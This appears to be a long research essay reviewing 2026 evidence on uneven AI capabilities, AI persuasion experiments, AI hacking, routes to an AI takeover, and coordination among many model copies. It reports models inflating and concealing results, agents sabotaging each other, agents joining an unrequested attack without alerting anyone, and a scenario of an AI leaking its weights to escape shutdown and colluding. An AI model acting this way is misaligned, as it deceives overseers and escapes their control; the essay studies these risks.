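| LifeSciBench | Life sciences | 59.9% | 60.3% |

Comparing these percentages takes some care, because one test may be harder than another, and a score near 100% can't rise much. OpenAI also ran Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with two changed settings, which may have contributed to the jump. Still, it is hard to imagine a person going from hopeless to nearly perfect at one kind of reasoning in a few months while hardly improving in biology. ExploitBench and ExploitGym also sound as if they test the same skill, so anyone who saw only the perfect score would overestimate how reliably Astra can break into software.

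The profile looks least like a human's in research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in which two models had to invent a new way of training AI. A human team had recently published a method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, but neither tested model had seen the paper. Each had 3,000 hours on specialised chips, no internet access, and instructions to beat a strong existing method.

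GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower. Correcting for the slowdown reduces the figure to 15%, and Sol seems to have achieved that by copying earlier methods. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 devised a method that didn't improve performance.

Both models also overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs, which would sometimes make a useless method look good by luck, and their transcripts show they knew this would inflate the scores. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its final write-up, and Sol left them out of its own.

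Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, did better, with Astra scoring highest, but both had probably seen the human paper in training. Astra partly rebuilt the published method without mentioning it. Neither model fully matched the original result, which suggests that carrying out a research idea is a bottleneck, as well as coming up with one.

This test makes the models look worse than it should because it compares them with a published success. Most researchers with the same budget and no knowledge of the paper would probably have failed to match the human method too. The test also covered only one task. It doesn't show that the models are worse than an ordinary researcher, but it does show that near-perfect mathematics didn't come with an equal ability to invent methods. People would probably also expect a human with Astra's record in mathematics to report an experiment honestly,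 and that expectation was wrong for both of the models tested first.

Epoch AI also gave models 11 tasks from its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the standards for human employees. In one pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was studying so little room to write that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models, whereas a careful research assistant would have suspected the set-up. The models did better on clearly defined work such as data analysis, and worse when a task required judgement.

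Not all the remaining gaps are so strange. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, calls Anthropic's newest model almost a general intelligence and says its weaknesses are no longer simple errors. He asked it to recreate a famously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the second was a childish game about ringing bells. The model fixed both problems within minutes, but only after Mollick pointed them out. Many human experts have also designed accurate but joyless courses, so this example suggests that the model's profile may be becoming a little more familiar.

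### What the scores have in common

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's account does not easily fit the well-established finding that AI models that do well on one benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) usually do well on others. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks put the models in exactly the same order. Even between benchmarks in different fields, such as coding and mathematics, the median was 0.68.

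Other researchers have found the same pattern in larger samples. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) examined 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance. An earlier analysis of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac found a figure of about 66%. Both figures are higher than is usual for humans. Epoch AI relies on this pattern when it combines 41 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

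However, a single factor can appear even if the abilities are unrelated. Suppose release date explains 80% of the variation in models' coding scores and 80% of the variation in their mathematics scores, because developers improve everything every year. If the remaining 20% is unrelated, the two scores will still have a correlation of 0.8, but the correlation among models released in the same month would be zero. Epoch AI warns about this effect, since almost any test will rank a 2025 model above one from 2019.

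Krakauer tried to reduce the problem by analysing shorter periods separately. On four benchmarks, one factor explained 92% of the variance among models from 2023 and early 2024. Among models from late 2024 and 2025, when developers had begun to train models specifically for reasoning, it explained only 64%. The drop is consistent with abilities becoming less correlated, but the second group contained just four models, so the evidence is weak. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, studies have also differed on whether there are one, two or three factors, mainly because they tested different generations of models on benchmarks that weren't varied enough.

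The correlation also gives no information about people. Most humans do very well on simple visual puzzles and little better than chance on doctoral-level science questions, and for years many models had the opposite pattern. A single scale would have to place those models both above and below the average person. So the shared factor may be a good way to compare models but a bad way to decide whether AI has reached the level of a human genius.

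Results on real work illustrate how useful the factor is. In October 2026 Astra shared the top place on Epoch AI's index, with Fable 5.1 just behind, and these two models also did best on the staff's tasks. The index was a good guide to which models would do best, but no guide to whether their work would be good enough. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the next models to top the index also fell short of the employee standard. Someone writing a threat model usually needs to know whether a system's work would be good enough, because an attack depends on whether the system can do a particular job.

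### Gaps that close

Gaps in the profile often don't last. Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, and Astra, one generation later, scored 99.9%. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of their attempts at its basic difficulty. Epoch AI removed a simple chart-making task from its staff test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. A safety plan that relies on AI being unable to do something may therefore fail with the next release.

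Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible reasons the gaps close. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at unrelated tasks, and developers can only improve performance on all of them together. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers work on each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both worlds.

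After the main factor, the next largest pattern was a tendency to be good at acting as an agent and poor at vision and advanced mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five models that showed it most were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models' other abilities hadn't fully kept pace. Epoch AI treats this as slight evidence for the contingent world, since the pattern was barely distinguishable from noise.

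In a contingent world, a gap closes when a developer notices it and pays to close it. Gaps that no benchmark measures could last for years, including some that matter to a threat model. But an attacker doesn't need a system without gaps. Mollick thought that a few hours of human work a week could fill the gaps in a business that Fable 5.2 had planned. A person or another program could likewise fill the gaps in a harmful plan.

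### Predictions for the next generation

If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right, the next models will surpass the best humans in more fields and still fail at some things most people find easy. The largest gains will come where developers have plenty of data and an automatic way to score attempts. Another large improvement in mathematics won't bring a similar improvement in research judgement unless developers train for that too. Different companies' models will also continue to have different weaknesses.

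If one underlying ability matters most, the next models will improve at nearly everything together, including tasks their developers never thought of. A model well ahead of Astra on Epoch AI's index should be clearly better at inventing training methods, even without special preparation. It should also fail in strange ways less often, whatever the task.

Both sides expect scores on well-known benchmarks to rise, so those scores can't show which side is right. Epoch AI suggests using an unusual test that hasn't leaked into the training data and seeing whether it correlates with the general factor. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, and because tests that the best models fail attract the most attention. The first scores on each new benchmark, from before developers have had time to train for it, would be especially useful. If the index predicts those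 scores as well as it predicts scores on old benchmarks, there probably is a deep general ability. If scores on new benchmarks keep starting low and rise only once companies begin to work on them, then developers are adding skills one at a time.

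## Whether an AI takeover would need charisma and persuasion

If a machine's abilities can develop separately, an AI could be brilliant at engineering and hopeless with people. Whether such an AI would be safe depends on how power can be gained. If the only way is to win people over, as a candidate or a cult leader does, the AI couldn't take over, and its developers could watch for improving social skills and worry less about its other abilities. But if there are other ways, testing its social skills would miss most of the danger.

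Most people who think an AI takeover is possible believe persuasion is only one way it could happen. Their arguments also rely on the AI paying people, breaking into computer systems, inventing new technology, and receiving authority from people who find it useful.

### How much charm each route needs

Persuasion needs some social skill, though often less than the word "charisma" suggests. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of a language model that caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that didn't exist. They came because they believed an announcement, not because the model had charmed them.

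Paying people takes even less charm. Most adults have worked for somebody they didn't like, and an employer who pays on time and gives clear instructions can usually find staff. An AI would first have to earn or steal the money, and large payments leave records, but neither problem has much to do with personality.

Breaking into a computer through a software flaw takes no charm, because the flaw works the same way whoever finds it. Some intruders also trick an employee into letting them in, which takes a plausible message and perhaps a little knowledge of the company.

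New technology could give an AI power that nobody had agreed to give it. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation with Timothy B. Lee, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation group METR imagines superintelligent systems directing people and robots in laboratory research until they have tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that a superintelligence might need only a couple of assistants with access to a laboratory. Wages might be enough to recruit them. The invention itself is the doubtful part, and Lee thinks it could take decades even with a lot of clever AI.

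Scott Alexander describes the last route in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten. He helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI systems become superintelligent within a few years. The AIs in the scenario ask for money, factories and government support, and they get all three because investors want a share of the profits and the American government is afraid of falling behind China. Alexander also expects governments to set aside zones where AIs can build without the usual regulations.

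An AI that gains authority this way needs a good track record more than charm. Companies readily let people without charisma manage their accounts. Patel's point that power comes from authority and trust applies here, since people can come to trust a system simply because it keeps being right.

So only the first route depends heavily on winning people over. It is also the route researchers have tested most thoroughly, in seven studies from 2025 and 2026 with more than 100,000 participants in total.

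### What the persuasion experiments found

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant debated either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4 for about ten minutes. Half the opponents received a few personal details about the participant, including age, education and political party.

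When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with the opponent were 81% higher than in an ordinary debate between two people. That means GPT-4 was more persuasive in about 64% of the cases where the two kinds of opponent weren't equally persuasive (1.81/2.81). Without the details, the odds were 22% higher, a difference that could easily have been chance. Human debaters did no better with the details than without them.

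The experiment can't show that giving GPT-4 personal details about the listener made it more persuasive. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) reported in *Author Correction* that they had made a calculation error, and that the difference between GPT-4 with the details and GPT-4 without them was not statistically significant (P = 0.07). The result had looked like evidence that AI is dangerous because it can tailor an argument to the listener.

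A much larger study suggests that personal details help only a little. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after. Giving the model personal information about them moved their ratings only 0.4 points further on average.

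Extra training and better instructions helped much more, raising persuasiveness by as much as 51% and 27% respectively. The most effective instruction was to use facts and evidence. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Telling the model to appeal to the listener's moral values, which sounds more like what a charismatic speaker does, worked worse than the simple instruction.

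Larger models were also more persuasive, but the researchers estimated that training with ten times as much computing power would add only 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. With extra training in persuasion, a model small enough to run on a laptop was about as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. Developers therefore can't assume that only the largest models will be persuasive.

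The gains in persuasion came with a loss of accuracy. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The false claims don't seem to have caused the gains, because another model was no more persuasive when told to make things up. More likely, a model that makes many claims in a short time gets a larger share of them wrong.

### Against people who were trying hard

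Volunteers in an online debate may not care much whether they win. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) therefore paid the human persuaders for success. Of the 1,242 participants, 888 took a ten-question quiz and earned money for right answers. During the quiz, most of them chatted with either a paid human or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The persuader argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others.

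The quiz takers went along with Claude 67.5% of the time and with the human persuaders 59.9% of the time. When the persuader argued for a wrong answer, they went along with Claude 46% of the time and with the humans 35%. People who took the quiz alone got 70% of the answers right, while those persuaded by Claude got 55% right on questions where it argued for a wrong answer. In a follow-up, another model, DeepSeek v3, was not significantly more persuasive than the humans overall.

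Results across the wider research were also mixed. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled the existing studies and found almost no average difference in persuasiveness between language models and people. Much of the variation between studies depended on the model, the subject and the format of the conversation, so the average is weak evidence of what the best systems can do in a live conversation.

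Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared the best AI systems with the best human persuaders they could find. These included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had helped to choose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. Across four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations. AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did, who moved them 8.3 points. None of the 275 people who tried to change opinions in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

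The same researchers then traced the AI's lead to the length and speed of its messages. The debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to write, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When they held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. It also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37.

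The AI won mainly because it could say more in the time available, which is hardly charisma in the usual sense. At an ordinary speaking pace of 150 words a minute, one of its replies would take two minutes to read aloud, so it might lose much of its lead in a phone call. But in an experiment on charitable giving, people rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than professional fundraisers.

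### Whether persuasion has a ceiling

Alexander thinks AI might become far more charming than any human. On Astral Codex Ten, he compares Bill Clinton's charm with Usain Bolt's speed. Both men are at the far end of a bell curve, which extends further when there are more people. He thinks it would be an odd coincidence if the most charming human were exactly at the limit of possible charm, and Amodei's critics make the same argument about intelligence.

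That seems right, but persuasion differs from sprinting because it depends on changing someone else's mind, and the listener may set a limit that no speaker can pass. In the contest with the debaters, 48% of the people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with the different human groups. The AI had a big lead, but about half of the opponents were still unconvinced.

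Alexander "weakly" predicts that superhuman persuasion is possible, but he says the *AI 2027* scenario would change little without it, because the AIs would get their money and factories anyway. Refuting the idea of a hypnotic AI therefore doesn't refute the scenario.

### From a changed opinion to loyalty

A follower makes sacrifices for a leader, obeys on matters that never came up at the start, and stays loyal when friends and newspapers argue against the leader. Agreeing more with a statement after ten minutes doesn't make someone a follower in this sense. Political leaders who take power need at least some such followers for years.

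The changes in the experiments fade quickly by comparison. In the large 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

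Getting people to act is also different from changing their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their own names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, conversations averaging about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the models and instructions that changed opinions most didn't produce the most signatures. Giving people information about the issue was the best way to change their minds but the least effective of eight ways to get them to sign. The extra signatures came mostly from people who had already supported the cause.

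That last result may matter more for a takeover than any change of opinion. An AI that wanted helpers could look for people who already agreed with it and give them something to do, which is easier than converting opponents. On the other hand, a signature costs almost nothing. In the experiment with professional fundraisers, the AI raised donations by 21 pence out of a possible £1 and the fundraisers by 7 pence, and about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. Nobody has shown that an AI can get strangers to risk their jobs for it. (Some people do become attached to chatbots, and users protested when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, but they were asking for a product back and weren't following its orders.)

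### Influence that no person could have

A human leader can hold a conversation with only a few people at a time. The professional fundraisers in the 2026 experiments had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. A chatbot service that has 100 million conversations a day handles that many in less than nine seconds. At that scale, even a tiny effect on each user could add up, without the service ever having to move a crowd with a speech.

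Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could change people's political views during ordinary use. They built their own chatbot, and 3,160 people used it for everyday questions. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could do so naturally.

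The hidden campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point of support on a yes-or-no question. A single open conversation about the subject moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The hidden campaign failed partly because the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned it in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten users never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added features to the site to prompt talk about economics. A passing remark also persuaded people much less than a proper discussion. Users rated the chatbot as more biased than the control group did, and were less willing to continue using it.

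One percentage point could still decide a close election, as Velez and colleagues point out. But a system trying to change what millions of people believe without their noticing would make slow progress.

An AI has far more influence when someone asks it what to choose. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular readers picked an e-book from a large catalogue in which a random fifth of the books were secretly "sponsored". With an ordinary search page that put sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one, hardly more than the 20% expected by chance. With a chatbot instructed to promote those books, 61.2% did. A clear "Sponsored" label lowered this only to 55.5%, a difference that could have been chance. When the chatbot had to hide the promotion, 40.7% still chose a sponsored book, and most of these people noticed no bias.

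Readers probably had no strong reason to prefer one unfamiliar novel to another, so these figures would be much lower for a choice that people cared about. But the readers had come for a recommendation and mostly took it, whereas the chatbot in the basic income experiment had to bring up a subject that the user hadn't asked about. An AI that people consult every day about hiring, medicines or investments would also be giving advice that people had asked for. Its influence would seem to depend less on a politician's charm than on the authority people give to something useful.

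Unlimited patience is a more doubtful advantage. An AI can answer the same objection a thousand times, but long contact also gives people more chances to catch it saying something false. In the quiz experiment, Claude's lead over the human persuaders started at about 13 points and shrank by about a point with each question, to about four by the tenth. Liu and colleagues found that after people had confidently rejected one of Claude's wrong answers, they went along with Claude 61% of the time, down from 73%. There was no such drop for the human persuaders. An AI that meant to deceive people for years would have to avoid such mistakes with nearly everyone, because outsiders can ask a chatbot the same question repeatedly and publish the answers.

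### Hacking became dangerous earlier

On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander predicted in 2025 that AI would scare people with hacking before it scared them with bioterrorism. His reasons were that AI was improving especially fast at programming, that hacking needs no laboratory supplies, and that there are more hackers than would-be terrorists. He didn't compare hacking with persuasion, but his reasons suggest that hacking would come first there too. Like programming, hacking also gives quick feedback, which winning loyalty doesn't.

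Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 caused alarm. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model had by itself found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in every major operating system and web browser. It could also combine several flaws into one attack. Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations so that they could repair their software first.

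*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. In November 2025, the institute had estimated that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, or growing nearly threefold a year. In February it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend.

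Some experts thought the alarm was exaggerated. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) described a much calmer mood among security specialists a month after the announcement. According to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026), progress might depend less on fully autonomous hacking than on how well people direct such models and check their results.

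In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and concluded that Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into working attacks had jumped to about seven months ahead of the trend. It was less clear how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice. Anthropic had launched a programme worth over $100 million to secure important software, and an older model would probably have found many flaws too in a search on that scale.

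That verdict seems fair, and seven months is not long. Later in June, Uren (2026) reported in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had warned that AI was increasing the speed and scale of cyber threats. In Uren's reading, the agencies no longer believed that anyone could keep these abilities out of the wrong hands. By September, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had also carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for.

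By the end of 2026, AI could break into well-defended software, which required no charm. Its most careful attempt to change people's political views without their noticing, however, had moved those views by about one point. A developer who had tested only for social skills would have missed the hacking ability, which was the more urgent danger.

### Institutions that people still control

Sceptics can accept all of this and still doubt that it leads to a takeover. People can change stolen passwords, banks can freeze accounts, and courts can cancel contracts. A hacker who controls a factory's computers can stop the machines but can't make the staff come to work. On this view, hacking and money let an AI cause damage or buy services, but the power to give orders stays with institutions that people run.

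The AI would also need those people for a long time. Cotra uses the term "self-sufficient AI" for systems that could run the mines, power stations and chip factories they depend on even if every human died. She thinks such systems will more likely than not exist within ten years. Lee puts the chance at under 10% within twenty years, and his middle estimate is fifty years. He points to a company whose simple delivery robots worked well six years ago and still aren't everywhere. He also imagines everybody who works in the semiconductor industry disappearing, leaving only the machines and the textbooks. The rest of humanity might need decades to get the factories running again, because so much of the knowledge is in the workers' heads.

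Cotra suggested that an AI might manage much earlier if it directed people through cameras and earpieces. Lee agreed this was possible in theory, but he thought it would take tens of millions of people and doubted they would "put up with that".

He may be right about an AI that people know to be hostile. But people put up with a lot from an ordinary employer, and an AI that paid well and had a respectable company behind it might seem like one. Human rulers have also held on to power while depending on workers. Cotra and Lee mainly disagree about how soon an AI could do without people. That matters enormously for the risk of extinction, but less for the risk that people lose control while AI still depends on their work.

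Lee's point about permits and the sceptics' reply are both much weaker if the institutions hand over authority themselves. A bank won't freeze the account of a system it has put in charge of its accounts, and a government that relies on AI to defend its networks against other AI will hesitate to switch it off. Alexander's AIs wouldn't have to get past the local officials in Lee's example, because the officials' superiors want the factories built.

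Lack of charm alone doesn't make an AI safe. Useful and reliable systems are the most likely to gain authority, and people may not think of them as ambitious.

### Experiments that could settle it

The persuasion studies should last longer and ask more of their participants. Researchers could give some volunteers an AI adviser and others a human one for a year, then compare how often each group follows the advice when it costs them money or their friends disagree. If the AI's influence fades, as it has in studies so far, a takeover through personal loyalty will look unlikely. If it grows with daily use, ten-minute experiments are a poor test of whether an AI could win that loyalty.

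Researchers could also test Lee's doubt about whether people would obey. A manager that is openly an AI could hire people at normal wages for harmless work and give them gradually stranger instructions, while the researchers record when the workers refuse or report it. Comparing these workers with a second group under a human manager would show how much of the resistance is due to the manager being an AI.

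It would help to measure what happens after an AI hacks into a network. Most tests count the AI as successful once it gains access, but the sceptics doubt that it could keep control once people noticed. A company could have an AI agent attack a sealed copy of its network while its usual staff defend it, and time how long they take to regain full control. If they need only an afternoon, the sceptics have a strong case. If they can't do it without another AI's help, the company's safety already depends on trusting that AI.

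## Whether the threat is one mastermind or many copies

A company runs thousands or millions of instances of the same AI model at once, most of them on unrelated jobs, whereas fiction usually portrays a dangerous AI as one mind with one plan. If the model turned out to be misaligned, its instances might conspire, or they might just all make the same mistake without coordinating. Finding a ringleader could stop a conspiracy, but it wouldn't correct a mistake that every instance makes.

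### Karnofsky's calculation

Holden Karnofsky made the best-known argument about numbers in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022). He argued that AIs no more capable than people could defeat humanity if there were enough of them and they worked together, even without the irresistible weapons that other authors had imagined a superintelligence inventing. He compared these AIs to a huge, fast-growing population of skilled people on another planet who try to bring down civilisation using only the internet.

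Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so a developer with enough computing power to train one can probably also run a great many copies. Karnofsky took his figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra and assumed that human-level AI would arrive around 2036. On those figures, training takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or roughly 300 million years, which is equivalent to running 300 million copies for a year each.

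That would be over a thousand times Google's workforce, and about 6% of the world's five billion working-age people. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware, or find ways to run more copies on the hardware they had. One reader objected that a developer might spend its whole budget on training and have nothing left to run the model. Karnofsky replied that anyone who could raise the money for a speculative project could probably raise as much again once the project had worked.

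With 2026 figures, the population is much smaller. California's law on frontier AI covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which is a ten-thousandth of Karnofsky's figure but still a very large training run. Running a copy may also take less computation than he assumed. A language model needs roughly two operations per token for each parameter it uses (parameters are the numbers that make up its weights). Developers rarely publish these counts, but a model that used 100 billion parameters and wrote 50 tokens a second would need about 10¹³ operations a second. Dividing 10²⁶ by that rate gives 10¹³ seconds of running time, enough to run about 300,000 copies for a year. If the training had taken three months, the same machines could run about 1.3 million copies at once.

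This is closer to the staff of a very large company than to a rival of humanity, but the estimate includes only the computing power of one training run, and AI companies also need computers to serve their customers. A modern AI chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so Amodei's country of 50 million geniuses would need half a million chips at perfect efficiency, and perhaps several million in practice. Chip makers already sell millions a year. The argument is weaker on the quality of the copies, because Karnofsky assumed AI that could do anything a remote worker can, and the best models of autumn 2026 still fell short of Epoch AI's standards for its own staff.

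The number of copies also matters only if they work together against people. Karnofsky assumed they would, to see what would follow. Some people hope that rival companies' AIs would keep one another in check, but he answered that if AIs are willing to join forces, only their total strength relative to humans' matters. When readers asked why they would be willing, he said there was no clear answer, but thought that AIs made by very similar methods could well have more in common with one another than with people.

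### What copies share

Copies of a model share its weights, and therefore its knowledge, tendencies and errors. But each copy has its own context, which includes its instructions, documents and a record of what it has done so far. It has no information about what the other copies are doing unless somebody connects them.

Because copies share weights, they behave more alike than people usually do. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents started building a computer game at the same moment, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. In a writing workshop where agents could choose any subject, several called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Other agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity, and soon set up programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In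 one run, the system accepted 117 of their 2.4 million requests.

Small differences in context can make copies of a model act less alike. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents saw the same record and chose between two options. Groups running a model called Sol averaged 6.00 completions. The average rose to 7.25 when each agent also received a different number, but fell to 5.12 when all nine received the same number. The differences between the agents seem to have helped, since giving them all the same number did not. Agents running another model, Haiku, all chose the same option whatever they received.

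Identical weights don't guarantee shared goals either. Anthropic set three copies of the same model to work on one program and told each to translate it into a different programming language, without telling them about one another. With every model, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work. Most runs with two older models ended by force or were never resolved, while 98% of runs with the newer Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

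These copies fought because their aims came from their instructions. If training had instead given them all the same aim for the world, such as more computers for AI, they could have worked towards it without ever communicating. But if training makes each copy want a high score for itself, even copies with identical weights may be rivals, like two people who want the same job.

### One actor, rival factions or an economy

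Anyone who expects AI copies to act as a single conspirator has to expect them to share an aim as well as weights. Such a conspiracy would be unusually good at keeping secrets. Suppose a plot has 1,000 members, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of revealing it. The chance that at least one of them talks is about 63% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) if they decide independently, but 0.1% if they are copies that always decide alike.

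Real copies seem to fall somewhere in between. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work alone on a test. About 1,200 of them organised instead, and about 700 joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the group "not a perfectly coherent intelligence" and notes that some agents declined to join. Yet investigators found no agent that had alerted the company, even among those that declined.

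Several different AIs might also compete for power. In a variation on the *AI 2027* scenario, a misaligned American system called Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal it, then forms an alliance with China's leading AI. When the American government orders it shut down, Agent-4 publishes its own weights, and more than a dozen governments start using it. The two allies estimate that they have only a 10% chance of taking over, so they bargain with Elara-3, an American AI that is loyal to its makers. China's AI gets half of outer space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 manages the last quarter for the United States and its allies. The three then design a new AI to enforce the deal.

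Competition protects people somewhat in this story, since an AI negotiates for them and they keep the earth. But most governments never learn about the deal. The scenario also assumes that copies of Agent-4 in a dozen countries, working for governments that distrust one another, all keep the same goal. The fight over programming languages is a reason to doubt this, although Agent-4 is supposed to have long-term goals that don't depend on its instructions.

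*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) summarises Eric Drexler's 2019 model of AI services as the view that superintelligent abilities are more likely to come from many services with limited tasks than from a single agent. A service that translates contracts, for example, doesn't need to plan for next year. Limited tasks make a plot less likely, but they don't prevent accidents when services interact. The largest companies have also put much of their effort into general-purpose models, so the services of 2026 are often the same model with different instructions, and they share its errors.

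Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind take up this idea in their patchwork hypothesis. They think general intelligence may first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it alone. To write a financial report, one agent might ask a second to find company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse the trends, then combine their results. Businesses would have reason to build such networks because the best model is too expensive for most tasks, and a cheaper specialist is often good enough.

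Such a network might become generally intelligent without anyone noticing. A developer can test a new model before releasing it, but a network that grows out of many companies' products has no release date. It could also improve suddenly if someone added a better way of assigning tasks. People might be part of it, doing small jobs while the agents set the goals. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for networks that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone.

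The hypothesis looks less likely to be right about how general ability will first arrive, because single models have become much more general since 2025. Its warning about tests has held up better, because a network of strong models can still do things that nobody tested the individual models for.

Patel's automated firms would be more tightly organised than such a network. They would gain power by outcompeting firms run by people, without needing to plot, and each might look like an ordinary successful company. But the differences between these pictures may not last, because a loose market of services would come to resemble a single actor if one agent assigned most of the work.

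### What teams of agents do well

Teams of agents do best when the work can be divided into parts and a computer can check each part. In 2026 dozens of Claude agents took 11 days to produce the first computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. According to Anthropic, the work had been expected to take years. The agents proved 30,300 smaller theorems and used 29,500 of them in the final proof, which is more than five times as long as the main library of computer-checked mathematics.

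DAPLab, a laboratory at Columbia University, helped build the software that made this possible (DAPLab, 2026). The software arranges mathematical statements in a tree that records which ones depend on which, so agents can work on separate parts in parallel. The agents also don't have to check one another's work, because the proof checker rejects any step that doesn't follow. Few teams that build a product or plan an attack have such a reliable way to catch errors.

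Searching software for flaws also divides well among many agents. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and 15 open-source projects to search. Working this way, agents running Mythos Preview found 266 flaws while reading and writing 27 million tokens, whereas agents working separately found 21 with 6.5 million. The team found about three times as many flaws per token, but roughly half of the flaws it found were in code the separate agents hadn't been told to search. In the code that both searched, the two methods were about equally efficient. Both methods found only 12 of the same flaws, so a defender would benefit from using both.

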